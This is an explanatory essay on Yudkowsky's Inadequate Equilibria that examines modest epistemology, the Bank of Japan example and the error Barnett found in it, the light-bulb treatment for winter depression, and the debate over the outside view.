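# Yudkowsky's case against modest epistemology in Inadequate Equilibria

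## What modest epistemology says, and when the book thinks experts can be beaten

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is a short book about when a person can reasonably expect to know better, or do better, than the experts and institutions around them. Yudkowsky is a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that published the book. He put the first chapter online on 28 October 2017 and released the full book on 16 November. MIRI works on artificial intelligence, but *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* points out that the book is not about AI. The opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), asks when you should think that you may be able to do something unusually well, and contrasts two ways of answering. Yudkowsky rejects the first, which he calls modesty or modest epistemology, and defends the second,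 which he calls inadequacy analysis.

### The modest view

Modest epistemology is the view that you should be very reluctant to trust your own reasoning against experts, majorities or averages. Yudkowsky uses the name for a family of positions that rest on similar arguments.

The most explicit statement of modest epistemology is Hal Finney's essay *Philosophical Majoritarianism*. Finney, a software developer, proposed starting from the majority's opinion on most questions and leaving it only for very strong reasons. Suppose people's opinions form a bell curve, with the average at the peak and the truth at a distance $d$ to one side. The only people who would lose by adopting the average opinion are those already closer to the truth. They lie between the peak and a point $2d$ away from it, on the same side as the truth. That stretch is within one half of the curve, so it holds fewer than half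 the people, and the majority gain by switching.

Finney gives no formula, but suppose people's estimates follow a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ and their average misses the truth by $d$. The share of people who would do better to keep their own view is then $\Phi(2d/\sigma) - 1/2$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below $x$. That share is 34% if the average misses by half a standard deviation and 8% if it misses by a tenth.

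This argument is sound for a random member of the crowd, provided the curve is symmetric. It applies less well to someone with real information about where they stand on the curve. Finney answered that overconfidence makes nearly everyone feel they belong to the lucky minority, so the feeling shouldn't count for much. He also noticed that most people reject majoritarianism, which seems to give a majoritarian a reason to reject it too. He replied that overconfidence was unlikely to have led him to a doctrine that devalues his own opinions, and that in practice people follow the crowd more than they admit.

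Another argument for modesty uses the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that unskilled people often rate their own skill highly. In the original study, as Yudkowsky reports it, people in the bottom half of the test results thought they had beaten about 60% of test-takers, and people in the top half thought they had beaten about 70%. On this argument, because the two groups' estimates are so similar, your impression of being good is weak evidence that you are, and you should fall back on the base rate, a 50% chance that you are below average. But this treats weak evidence as no evidence. The two groups' estimates did differ, and most people have better evidence about their abilities than a feeling after a test.

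Another argument for modesty appeals to symmetry. You hear someone assert X, which seems wrong to you, and conclude that they have poor standards of evidence. They hear you deny X and conclude the same about you. Each of you has observed only that the other disagrees, which can't favour either side. Yudkowsky credits this argument to an Oxford advocate of effective altruism (the movement that looks for the ways of helping others that do the most good per dollar), but adds in a footnote that the speaker later said Yudkowsky had misunderstood him. "John", the friend whose doubts about Yudkowsky's criticism of the Bank of Japan open the chapter, said he rejects this kind of argument. So two of the people who illustrate modesty in chapter one disown it, though Finney and the unnamed head of an effective altruism organisation who expected to be below average at half of things do not.

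Yudkowsky distinguishes modesty from humility, by which he means avoiding overconfidence. A humble person checks their reasoning, looks for counter-evidence and concedes when beaten. A modest person, in his sense, defers because of who disagrees with them, before anyone has examined the reasons. Yudkowsky rejects modesty but still defers completely to the stock market on share prices, because he has a theory of why those prices are hard to beat.

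Throughout the debate, people distinguish the outside view, which means predicting a case from how similar past cases turned out, from the inside view, which means predicting it from a model of the case's own details and causes. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) gives an example of using the outside view. His father kept attending sales presentations for time-share holiday homes and coming out persuaded, while his family reminded him that people who buy time-shares regret it. He eventually turned the offer down, even though he still found the pitch convincing. Modesty roughly means treating your own opinions in general this way, with "people who feel as sure as I do" as the reference class, the set of cases you treat as similar.

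### Why the stock market is hard to beat

Alexander quotes the economist Robin Hanson's complaint that the book is "really two separate books", one on broken institutions and one on modesty. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Comment on SSC's review of Inadequate Equilibria*, connects the two by treating the material on institutions as an example of learning when to trust experts. If you can predict where experts will do badly, you don't need a general policy of deferring or not deferring to them.

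The book's predictions about when experts can be beaten start from an old joke. An economist points to a $20 bill on the ground, and another says it can't be real, because someone would have picked it up. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky mentions asking about twenty young people whether they had ever found a $20 bill in the street. Five had, one of them twice. So a bill you see on a quiet street is worth picking up. But if you think you see one that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station, it is probably a fake, or someone has glued it down, because many more people would have had to pass up free money for your perception to be right.

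Yudkowsky's extreme example of a system that is hard to beat is the short-term pricing of heavily traded shares relative to one another. Financial firms offer physics PhDs millions of dollars to work on it, and pay them more when they outperform. Traders find out quickly and often whether they have succeeded. Thousands of them can take part independently, and nobody has a veto. A trader who spots an error makes money by trading on it, and the trade itself pushes the price towards the right value. This last condition is especially important because it means one clever trader is enough to correct a price, even if the others are fools.

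Economists call such a price efficient, meaning only that you can't predict its average movement. Suppose you think a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of not moving. The expected gain (0.3 × $10) and the expected loss (0.2 × $15) are both $3, so you have no reason to buy or sell. Efficiency is also relative to the observer, because a company insider may well be able to predict the price when you can't.

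### What happens when a condition fails

Prices can stay wrong when no trade can correct them. Someone who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing it and selling it in the hope of buying it back later for less. Nobody can short a particular house. Yudkowsky imagines a town called Boomville with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 fools who believe prices can only rise, and 10,000 hedge fund managers who can see a crash coming. The fools bid against each other until half of them give up. The managers can decline to buy, but this doesn't lower the fools' bids. Prices end up predictably too high, and the managers can't profit from knowing it.

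Boomville's housing market is inefficient but also inexploitable. The book calls a mistake exploitable when an outsider who spots it can profit from it and so help correct it. It therefore predicts that Boomville will have many overpriced houses but few underpriced ones, because any investor can buy a bargain. An ordinary buyer there may well know better than the market that a house costs too much, but can use that knowledge only to avoid buying, or to sell a house they already own.

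Small frictions can have the same effect. During the 2016 US election, the betting site PredictIt gave Hillary Clinton a 60% chance of winning, while the larger Betfair gave her 80%. Buying Clinton at 60 cents on one site and Trump at 20 cents on the other would have guaranteed a dollar for 80 cents, a 25% return. But PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals and capped each bet at $850, and taxes reduced the return further. Yudkowsky calculated that buying Clinton shares on PredictIt would earn him about $30. He argues that the gap would have closed without those obstacles.

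For goods such as health, which have no market price, Yudkowsky introduces the concept of adequacy. A system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken the obvious opportunities to save that many lives at that cost. Whether they have depends on what people in the system compete for. In his toy model, researchers take any project that yields two citations per day of work, and grantmakers fund whatever brings them enough prestige per dollar. Nobody carries out a project that would save many lives but bring in neither citations nor prestige. One altruist could fix this if only one side of the system were at fault, but an altruistic researcher can't find a funder, and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher.

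The model also explains why spotting a system's failure rarely lets an outsider take over. Insiders already compete hard for other rewards, such as citations and prestige, and a newcomer with better ideas about saving lives still has to beat them at winning those. Yudkowsky calls forgetting this the Free Energy Fallacy. An outsider can sometimes get a better result for a purpose few insiders compete over, such as the health of one member of their own family.

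### Three causes of inadequacy

In the chapter "Moloch's Toolbox", Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups: decision-makers who wouldn't benefit from doing the right thing, people who can't reliably get the information they need, and bad Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, each person is making their best move given what everyone else is doing. The equilibrium is bad if everyone could be better off by changing their moves together.

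Yudkowsky's main example is babies who must be fed through a vein because their digestive systems don't function. The standard American formula took its fat from soybean oil. The book cites a trial, by way of a popular health book, in which babies who already had liver damage received either soybean oil or fish oil. Of the 49 on soybean oil, 12 died and 6 needed liver transplants; of the 42 on fish oil, 3 died and 1 needed a transplant. For years, only one hospital, in Boston, could supply the fish-oil version, and the law barred its sale across state lines. By 2016, a doctor could apply for an emergency permit once a baby's liver was already failing.

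This went on partly because the decision-makers had little to gain from a large confirming study, which might have forced a change. They would have had to pay for and run it, but scientific credit goes mostly to whoever first suggests an effect. Meanwhile, the doctors and parents who understood the danger couldn't get others to believe them. Yudkowsky compares them to the honest seller of a used car, who says the car is sound exactly as a dishonest seller would. Alexander roughly estimates that of perhaps ten thousand affected parents, a tenth look into the condition online, and a tenth of those can tell this warning from the false ones about vaccines, which leaves a hundred people to move a federal agency. Science doesn't simply reward confirming studies because it is stuck in a bad equilibrium, in which universities hire people who publish in prestigious journals, the journals prefer discoveries,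 and a researcher or department that ignores this alone falls behind.

The headings are loose, and Yudkowsky admits that his sorting is somewhat arbitrary and that he gets cognitive bias in under "information" by sleight of hand. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson admired this part of the book, but in his *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017) he doubted how often anyone needs it. He estimated that in about two-thirds of his own fights with bureaucracies, one person could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. A defender can reply that a healthy system would work around such a person, and that the obstinate official is a decision-maker who doesn't benefit. That seems right as far as it goes, but it also shows how easily the headings can be stretched to cover a case offered against them.

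Yudkowsky warns that anyone who relaxes their self-criticism even slightly can argue that almost anything is inadequate, and that someone who finds inadequacy everywhere is no longer seeing what is there. As an example of a bad explanation, he offers the theory that the babies die because their parents don't really care about them. This fits his scheme and is simpler than his own account. But it predicts that few parents would go far out of their way for their babies, and in fact some drove for hours every month to fetch the fish-oil formula from Boston. He recommends continually checking explanations against the facts like this, and includes a case where his own judgement failed such a check. When a girlfriend began to see lopsided blobs of colour, he feared a stroke and fretted at the hospital's lack of urgency, but she was having a migraine.

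Yudkowsky also claims less for outsiders than "beating experts" suggests. He says that identifying the right side in an existing dispute between experts takes far less work than contributing something original to a healthy field, just as picking the winner of a fifty-kilometre race takes far less work than running it. His criticism of Japanese monetary policy took a side in an existing dispute. The next case was closer to an original contribution.

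### The light bulbs

Yudkowsky's wife had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. The usual treatment is to sit in front of a bright lamp called a lightbox, typically at 10,000 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface) for half an hour a day. By 2014 she had tried a small lightbox for an hour a day without success, but a stay in Chile during the northern winter did work. From this, Yudkowsky reasoned that the next thing to try was more light. He strung up 65 LED bulbs in the living room and another 65 in her bedroom, each equivalent to a 60-watt bulb, at a cost of roughly $600.

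Before starting, Yudkowsky had searched online for anyone who had tried this, and later he bought an academic volume on the disorder. He found nothing in either place. On the modest view, finding nothing is a warning. He spells out the argument that if 7% of the population have the severe form and half of them don't respond to lightboxes, the treatment could help some nine million Americans, and surely a company would be selling it. (The 7% looks high. *Patients' Experience of Winter Depression and Light Room Treatment* puts the disorder at 1% to 2.4% of the general population, with 10% to 20% in northern countries having a milder form. A smaller market makes the neglect a bit easier to believe.) But he didn't think medical research was adequate enough for the lack of results to mean much, and the test cost only $600.

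Her symptoms mostly lifted in the winter of 2015. They partly returned the following winter, when she mostly had fewer bulbs, but she still suffered much less than before. Alexander retells this as a cure, which is a little stronger than the footnote in *Inadequacy and Modesty*. Yudkowsky says there that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably, but he thinks it would work often enough to be worth trying in severe cases that resist other treatment.

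This was a good decision, because the possible benefit was large, the cost was small, and a failure would have been obvious within one winter. But it is weak evidence about light, since depression varies from year to year and people improve when they expect to. *BioClock*, the protocol of a recent trial of light therapy, describes an earlier trial with 96 patients in which 61% of those under bright light recovered within three weeks, compared with 32% of the control group. If about a third of patients recover without the treatment, a single recovery is little evidence of its cause. The relapse under fewer lights is better evidence because it links the dose to the symptoms in the same person, but it only compares one winter with another. Yudkowsky himself calls the anecdote cherry-picked. To learn how often laypeople outdo doctors this way, one would also need to know about the home remedies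 that didn't work.

Medical research had not entirely missed the idea. *Improvement in Fatigue, Sleepiness, and Health-Related Quality of Life with Bright Light* (Rastad, Ulfberg and Lindberg, 2011) reports that Swedish clinics had treated winter depression in brightly lit rooms since the 1980s and 1990s, and that 39 of 99 psychiatric departments that answered a survey offered the treatment. *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder* (2008) describes a randomised trial of the method with 50 adults. Depression scores fell by at least half for 13 of the 24 people analysed in the light-room group and for none of the 24 on a three-week waiting list. A waiting list doesn't control for patients' expectations, so the true effect is probably smaller than that gap suggests.

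Yudkowsky kept his lights on all day, whereas patients in the Swedish light rooms came for a morning session on ten consecutive days. Rastad and colleagues report that the rooms were lit at about 1,500 to 6,000 lux, so Yudkowsky's light, which he estimated at about 2,000 lux, was no stronger. If dose is intensity multiplied by time, half an hour at a 10,000-lux box gives 5,000 lux-hours, and six hours at 2,000 lux gives 12,000. The modest prediction that somebody must have thought of lighting the whole room was right. But the literature was thin for a treatment so common in Sweden. A 2007 Swedish review found only two published trials of light rooms and judged them insufficient.

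After the book came out, Sandkühler and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a treatment much closer to the bulbs, which they called BROAD light therapy, for "bright, whole-room, all-day". According to a later review, *The Role of Water-Soluble Vitamins and Vitamin D in Prevention and Treatment*, 62 participants had either six hours a day of whole-room light at home or half an hour a day at a 10,000-lux box. Both groups improved by similar amounts.

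So all-day light looks like a reasonable alternative to the box, but there is no sign of the large advantage that the story of the bulbs might suggest. It is harder to say how much of the improvement in either group came from light, since both had an active treatment. Estimates for ordinary light therapy vary widely. *A Comprehensive Overview of the Neural Mechanisms of Light Therapy* cites a pooled analysis of 19 trials that found a modest benefit of 0.37 standard deviations, while *BioClock* cites effects of 0.60 to 1.08.

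Brighter rooms might still do better. Giordano, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder*, credit Sandkühler's group with that suggestion and plan their own trial, using LEDs and reflectors to fill a room at home with parallel beams, like sunlight. But Yudkowsky's guess was about people like his wife, for whom a lightbox had already failed. A trial that compares averages across patients in general can find no difference whether the bulbs help many of those people or none.

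## The Bank of Japan example and the error found in it

Yudkowsky's leading example of a non-specialist knowing better than an institution began as a footnote in his report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". He needed to estimate how fast a country grows once it can no longer catch up by importing innovations. He thought Japan had the most advanced technology, which made it an obvious candidate, but he left it out because he considered its monetary policy "utterly deranged", as he puts it in *Inadequacy and Modesty*. Roughly, he thought the Bank of Japan, the country's central bank, wasn't creating enough money.

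Yudkowsky's friend "John" read the draft and asked how he claimed to know this. John could think of other reasons for a slump, such as a shrinking and ageing population, the low share of women in work, and heavy regulation. He also pointed out that macroeconomists have little data and tend to predict poorly. And he had seen Yudkowsky get contrarian claims badly wrong before.

Yudkowsky took the criticism from economics bloggers such as the economist Scott Sumner, who wants central banks to aim for steady growth in nominal GDP (a country's output in current prices). He trusted them because he had seen them make correct predictions and because their reasoning seemed sound as far as he could follow it.

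### How too little money can lower output

Suppose people have less money and total spending falls by 3%. If every price and wage also fell by 3% at once, people could buy exactly what they bought before. But wages are "sticky", because contracts fix them and workers resist cuts. A firm that used to take in $100 million and pay $70 million in wages now takes in $97 million and still owes $70 million. It cuts hours or jobs to protect its profits. When many firms do this, real GDP (output with price changes removed) falls below what the country's workers and factories could produce.

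Creating more money raises spending and puts the idle workers back to work. Once wages have caught up, extra money only raises prices. So on this theory, a central bank can recover lost output, but it can't make an economy grow faster forever.

Central banks normally raise spending by cutting short-term interest rates, but the Bank of Japan's rate first reached its floor near zero in 1999. Falling prices made this worse, because borrowers care about the real interest rate, which is the stated rate minus expected inflation. If the stated rate is zero, the real rate is 1% when people expect prices to fall by 1%, and −2% when they expect 2% inflation. The remedy was therefore to create money by buying bonds on a large scale and to convince people that prices would rise.

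### Why the mistake could last

Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody could gain by correcting the Bank. Its governors get no bonus when the economy grows. Investors may well know the policy is bad, but share prices already reflect this, so betting against Japanese shares earns nothing. It wouldn't change the policy either.

Markets behaved as though they had priced in the old policy. *Macroeconomic Effects of Unconventional Monetary Policy in Japan* (Fujita, Iiboshi and Shintani, 2026) describes the day in April 2013 when the Bank announced a much larger easing than investors expected. The Nikkei index of Japanese shares rose 2.2%, and the yen fell from 93.4 to 95.6 per dollar. An investor could have made money by foreseeing the change of policy, but not just by knowing that the old policy was bad.

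This account of incentives explains how a mistake could survive, but doesn't show that the Bank was making one. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that competent governors wouldn't have surprised him either. A reader of the chapter also pointed out a gap in the account. We might expect governors with nothing at stake either way to give in to political pressure, but Yudkowsky himself says that the government pressed them and they refused.

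The simplest explanation is that they sincerely disagreed with their critics, and some insiders still do. Kiuchi (2025), an economist who served on the Bank's Policy Board for five years from 2012, argues that Japan's underlying problem was declining productivity growth, which monetary policy can't solve.

### What happened in 2013

Less than a month after the exchange with John, the Bank changed course under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and heavy pressure from the new prime minister, Shinzo Abe, who had campaigned on monetary policy. Yudkowsky says the Bank set out to double the money supply. More precisely, as Fujita and colleagues report, it set out to double the monetary base (cash plus the deposits that commercial banks hold at the central bank). The base can double without doubling the money that households and firms have to spend.

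As evidence, Yudkowsky writes that Japan's real GDP grew by 2.3% immediately afterwards, when it had previously been trending downward. He concludes that the economy had been operating that far under capacity for lack of money.

Matthew Barnett checked this against official data in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (February 2023). Real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, but he could see no clear change in the trend after Kuroda took over. Inflation didn't settle at the Bank's 2% target either, and stayed low until 2022. Yudkowsky's footnote cites an article on Japan's recovery, but Barnett found that it gave no real GDP figures and dealt mainly with employment. He also struggled to see much effect on employment.

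Barnett was right about the trend. Hausman and Wieland (2015), in *Overcoming the Lost Decades?*, compiled these figures from the Japanese Cabinet Office and other official sources:

| Period | Real GDP growth | Real GDP growth per person aged 15–64 | Consumer price inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2007 (yearly average) | 1.1% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 2008–2012 (yearly average) | −0.2% | 0.5% | −0.2% |
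| 2013 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2014 | −0.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% (without the tax rise) |

The table suggests that Yudkowsky's 2.3% is growth from the last quarter of 2012 to the last quarter of 2013, whereas Barnett's 2.0% probably compares the two whole years. This difference hardly matters. The "falling" trend is a more serious problem, because it appears only if you start counting in 2008, so that the financial crisis dominates the average. In *Japan's Economy and Monetary Policy*, even the Bank's deputy governor, Himino (2025), describes real GDP as having grown steadily since 2004, except during the financial crisis and the pandemic.

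Looking at 2013 alone also makes the policy seem more effective than it was. Hausman and Wieland think some of that year's growth was a rebound from a recession in late 2012, and government spending was expansionary at first. In 2014, the government raised the consumption tax from 5% to 8%, and real GDP shrank. From the end of 2012 to the middle of 2015, growth averaged 0.9% a year, slightly less than before the crisis. These figures were already available when Yudkowsky published his account in 2017.

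But Japan's working-age population shrank by 3.8% over those two and a half years. Real GDP per working-age person grew by 2.4% a year, compared with 1.4% before the crisis and 1.8% in the United States over the same two and a half years. A graph of total GDP doesn't show this improvement. Hausman and Wieland warn that it's somewhat exaggerated, partly because a larger share of working-age people had jobs and many people over 65 work too. The adjustment also supports John's suggestion that population decline was a reason for Japan's slow growth.

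Barnett was also right about inflation. *Macroeconomic Effects and Spillovers from Bank of Japan Unconventional Monetary Policy* (Carrière-Swallow, Kindberg-Hanlon and Smirnov, 2025) dates inflation's rise above 2% to April 2022, during the global surge in prices after the pandemic.

### The replies

Barnett objected that one of the book's two main anecdotes, which Yudkowsky cites repeatedly, didn't show what Yudkowsky said it did. Barnett didn't conclude that the Bank had been wrong to print more money, and said he had no strong disagreements with Sumner's general view.

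Sumner replied that Kuroda's policy had certainly boosted real GDP, but that Yudkowsky's figure of "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive. He pointed out that share prices had risen as if investors expected growth, and that unemployment had fallen well below its level in the small boom of 2006. Growth had also held up better after the 2014 tax rise than after an earlier one in the 1990s. He added that even maintaining the old growth rate was an achievement while the working-age population was shrinking. He thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Barnett found this reasonable, and agreed that a modest benefit was plausible.

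Other readers argued that Japan had never fully tried the remedy. If the theory requires policy loose enough to produce inflation, and inflation barely rose, then nobody has tested whether such a policy would have produced a large gain.

This defence is half right. By early 2015, the Bank had raised the monetary base from 25% of GDP to 57%, so it had tried printing money. But it had not achieved the lasting 2% inflation that the money was supposed to bring. Yudkowsky had described the problem as too little money, and he presented 2013 as a rare case of a government taking his advice. If his advice was really to produce inflation by whatever means it took, the prediction is untested, and he shouldn't have counted it as confirmed.

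Yudkowsky does not appear to have answered Barnett. The online chapter still says that real GDP had been falling.

### How much the policy was worth

The example combines three claims: the Bank's policy was too tight, this cost Japan trillions of dollars, and a lay reader could know it. Most of the evidence supports the first claim, although economists disagree about how much looser policy helped.

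Haba, Izawa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Policy Effects since the Introduction of Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing*, used the Bank of Japan's model of the economy to estimate the effect of the easing. They ran the model with an assumed path for interest rates and inflation expectations without the easing, then compared the result with what happened. By their estimate, easing raised the level of real GDP by an average of 1.3% to 1.8% and inflation by an average of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points from 2013 to mid-2023. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed path, and the researchers work for the Bank, whose policy they were judging.

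Fujita and colleagues used a different method and found a smaller effect. They fitted a statistical model to monthly data on real GDP, inflation, long-term interest rates, the exchange rate, share prices and bank lending. They used three announcements that clearly surprised investors, in 2013, 2014 and 2016, to separate the effect of policy from other influences. They estimate that easing raised real GDP by 1.0% and inflation by 0.2 percentage points on average.

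In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Carrière-Swallow and colleagues measured how asset prices moved in the minutes around 151 of the Bank's policy announcements. They found that surprise easing was followed by higher industrial production and lower unemployment. But they also cite a survey of earlier studies in which the median effect on output was economically small, and a pooled analysis that found only weak evidence of any effect.

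These estimates let us check the "trillions" figure. Japan's economy produced about $5 trillion a year, so a 1% shortfall costs $50 billion a year. A loss of $1 trillion would take a 4% shortfall for five years, or a 2% shortfall for ten. A 4% shortfall would have to last ten years to reach $2 trillion, the least that "trillions" can mean.

On the Bank's figures, easing added roughly $670 billion to $920 billion in a little over ten years. On Fujita and colleagues' figure, it added about $550 billion in eleven years. These are gains from the policy Japan adopted, not losses from the earlier one. If tight money had cost the same 1.3% to 1.8% a year throughout the roughly 15 years of deflation before Abe, the loss would be between $1 trillion and $1.35 trillion. Yudkowsky's claim isn't absurd, but it's probably too high by a factor of two or more, unless bolder easing would have achieved much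 more than Kuroda's did.

Hausman and Wieland give that possibility some support, arguing that official estimates understate how much room Japan had to grow by raising demand. But Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate who in 1998 had urged Japan to create inflation, wrote in 2015 that the country was no longer operating far below potential. In passages reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, he adds that output per working-age adult had grown faster in Japan than in the United States since around 2000. He called the results of Abe's programme a favourable surprise, but doubted that the programme was aggressive enough to raise inflation for good.

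A smaller loss also weakens the original footnote. A 1.8% shortfall built up over 15 years would reduce annual growth by only about 0.12 percentage points, which is a weak reason to leave Japan out of an estimate of how fast advanced countries grow.

The Bank published its own review of the past 25 years in December 2024. investingLive's *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps* (2024) reports that the review gives the same estimate of 1.3% to 1.8% of GDP. The Bank concluded that easing had helped, but less than it had hoped, because it had struggled to change people's expectations. Kihara and Yamazaki (2024) report in *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy* that the review also described side effects, such as distortion of the government bond market. Kiuchi complains that the Bank barely studied these side effects empirically, so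 its verdict that the policy did more good than harm is less secure than its estimate of the benefits.

### Whether a lay reader could know

In August 2017, two months before Yudkowsky put his first chapter online, Gertler wrote in *Rethinking the Power of Forward Guidance* that economists could no longer blame Japan's stagnation on mismanaged monetary policy. Gertler, a macroeconomist at New York University and an outside adviser to the Bank, judged that a state-of-the-art programme had done very little to raise inflation. He thought this was because people who had lived with flat prices for years had to see inflation before they would believe in it. His paper shows that the experts hadn't settled the matter in the way the book suggests, though it doesn't vindicate the Bank's policy before 2013.

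Yudkowsky was also partly choosing between experts. He says he discovered while writing the chapter that Nobel laureates had criticised Japan's policy too. One reader objected that Hal Finney, who recommended following majority opinion, could have distrusted the Bank on the laureates' authority. Another had reached Yudkowsky's view by deferring to *The Economist*, and called the episode a win for modesty.

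A modest person can choose which experts to side with by asking what most economists outside the Bank think, without following any of the arguments. This would have led to the same conclusion Yudkowsky reached, so the example can't show that his method works better. That holds even though, as a defender can point out, Yudkowsky didn't know about the laureates when he wrote his footnote, and siding with one group of experts means judging the other group wrong.

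The example illustrates a narrower disagreement about what to think when a non-economist calls a central bank's policy deranged and you haven't looked into it. John suspected overconfidence. Yudkowsky thinks the remark alone is little reason to suspect it, because a central bank's incentives don't guarantee good policy. Yudkowsky was probably right about the direction of the Bank of Japan's error but overconfident about its size.

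Yudkowsky also misjudged what would test Sumner's theory. The theory is mainly about nominal GDP and implies that money has no lasting effect on real output, so one year of real growth is weak evidence for it. A lay reader has to pick the right expert and also understand what that expert's theory predicts, and Barnett argued in the discussion of his post that people can easily fail at either.

Yudkowsky calls the example "cherry-picked" and concedes that from the modest point of view it was the "unfairest test imaginable". Of all the policies he might recommend, governments are most likely to try the ones that prominent economists already support. A reader illustrated the problem by imagining someone with 50 policy ideas. Governments try 10 of them and 8 work, which looks impressive, but 30 of the untried ideas may be ones any expert could see were foolish.

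Yudkowsky replies that none of this affects his main point, that we shouldn't be surprised if a central bank makes a serious mistake even when eminent economists have explained it and the government has objected. Supporting this claim would require knowing how often central banks are wrong in such circumstances. Besides Japan, his only example in the chapter is a brief assertion that the European Central Bank was making the same mistake in 2015, at a cost of trillions of euros.

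## Blind empiricism and the overuse of the outside view

Yudkowsky was overconfident about how much the Bank of Japan's policy cost. A common remedy for overconfidence is to take the outside view and ask how similar predictions turned out. Yudkowsky thinks people overuse this remedy, but he opens the chapter *Blind Empiricism* (2017) with evidence in its favour.

### What the planning studies and Tetlock found

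Much of that evidence concerns the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting to finish a task sooner than experience suggests. Yudkowsky cites *Inside the Planning Fallacy* (2002), by the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross. By his account, they asked one group to describe in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group, asked only when they expected to finish, said four days before on average. Both groups finished three days before, on average.

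He also describes students who expected to finish an assignment ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline. In an earlier essay, *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky says that these students were Japanese and that the result came from a cross-cultural study, details the book leaves out.

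The shopping experiment is weaker evidence for the outside view than it looks. Planning in detail made people more optimistic and no faster. But as Yudkowsky describes it, nobody asked either group about previous Christmases, and the people who just named a date were off by only a day. The students' answers are stronger evidence, because the students would have forecast exactly right if they had gone by their own record.

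In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) help explain why people ignore such records. They found that people underestimate how long they will take to finish a task, but not how long others will. When people predict their own finishing times, they think about their plan for the task and explain past delays in ways that make the delays seem irrelevant.

The other evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies the accuracy of experts' predictions. He borrows Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who rely on theories and global beliefs, and foxes, who rely on data and local observations. Tetlock found that political experts who rely heavily on a simple overarching theory forecast substantially worse, on average, than other political experts.

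Yudkowsky accepts these findings but objects to the lesson people take from them, that theories get you into trouble. Tetlock's result is a warning about relying on one big idea, and the planning studies are about people predicting their own chores. Neither is a reason to avoid building a model of how something works and then testing it.

### Three conversations

Yudkowsky retells three conversations as evidence that people do overlearn the lesson. One was about writing code to test ideas in artificial intelligence. He wanted to see an experiment's design before its result so that he could try to predict the outcome. This would test his ability to foresee such results, an ability he thinks people will need once AI is smarter than humans and a failed experiment could kill them. It would also put his prediction on record, so nobody could later treat a result he had expected as evidence against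 his theory.

A MIRI supporter with a strong technical background objected, and Yudkowsky suspects that this person took "making a prediction" to be an alternative to doing the experiment. He concedes that most people are bad at dropping a theory once the facts go against it, and that they might be safer with no big theories at all. But he argues that someone who never makes predictions learns less from each experiment. Yudkowsky seems right, and one reader pointed out that you can practise predicting every time you are about to look something up.

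In another conversation, the founder of a web startup wanted to show users a primitive version of a product as soon as possible, to see whether they wanted it. Startup founders call this a "minimum viable product". Yudkowsky replied that a product is viable only if it is the best tool available for some particular task. Otherwise, users have no reason to switch to it, and you learn nothing from their refusal.

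Several readers took the founder's side. The blogger Peter McCluskey suggested that releasing early protects founders from overrating their understanding of users, and from growing so attached to a plan that they avoid testing it. Another reader said that early users find bugs and confusing screens even in a product they would never adopt. Yudkowsky allows for some of this. He suggests that founders predict which parts of the first working version a friend will dislike, then have the friend try it.

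A third reader pointed out that Eric Ries's *The Lean Startup*, a standard guide to minimum viable products, tells founders to list the assumptions their business depends on and then build products to test them. So Ries and Yudkowsky largely agree, and the founder seems to have picked up a cruder version of the advice. Yudkowsky also breaks his own rule here. People make predictions in advance so that nobody has to rely on their claims in hindsight, but when he discusses a version that users had already rejected, he says only that he thinks he could have predicted the rejection.

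The last conversation was with a founder from the effective altruism movement, whose product Yudkowsky disguises as "Snowshoes". Most companies in a related industry, "Flippers", were fairly small, so the founder expected his to grow no larger than their average. Yudkowsky said that people used the two products quite differently, and asked how many existing snowshoe users would benefit from the new model. The founder thought this sounded like fantasy compared with asking what the company had to do next. Yudkowsky wanted him to pick a target size and work backwards to what the company would need to do to reach it.

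Some independent evidence supports working backwards. *Backward planning* (2016) reports experiments in which people who planned a task in reverse, starting from its completion, made less biased predictions of how long it would take. This is a way of improving the inside view, since it still relies on the details of the task. A Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) post on Buehler's research also recommends ways to improve the inside view.

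Yudkowsky and the founder also disagreed about prices. Preassembled "Deluxe" Flippers sold on average for much more than "Basic" ones, although Flippers were easy to assemble. The founder used these averages to estimate what he could charge. Yudkowsky thought the gap might exist because price-sensitive customers all bought Basic, and said nobody should count on a premium they couldn't explain. In this case, the outside view could have made the founder too optimistic.

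Sarah Constantin, a data scientist, sympathised with the founder. She trusts herself to fix a computer program by thinking about it, but not to set a price that way, so when she freelances she guesses and sees what people will pay. She thinks the founder may have been unwilling to bet his company on reasoning he had no grounds to trust. She also thinks that people who say they have no model often have one they would rather not spell out, because doing so would oversimplify it. If so, Yudkowsky may have mistaken doubts about his own theory for a distrust of theory in general.

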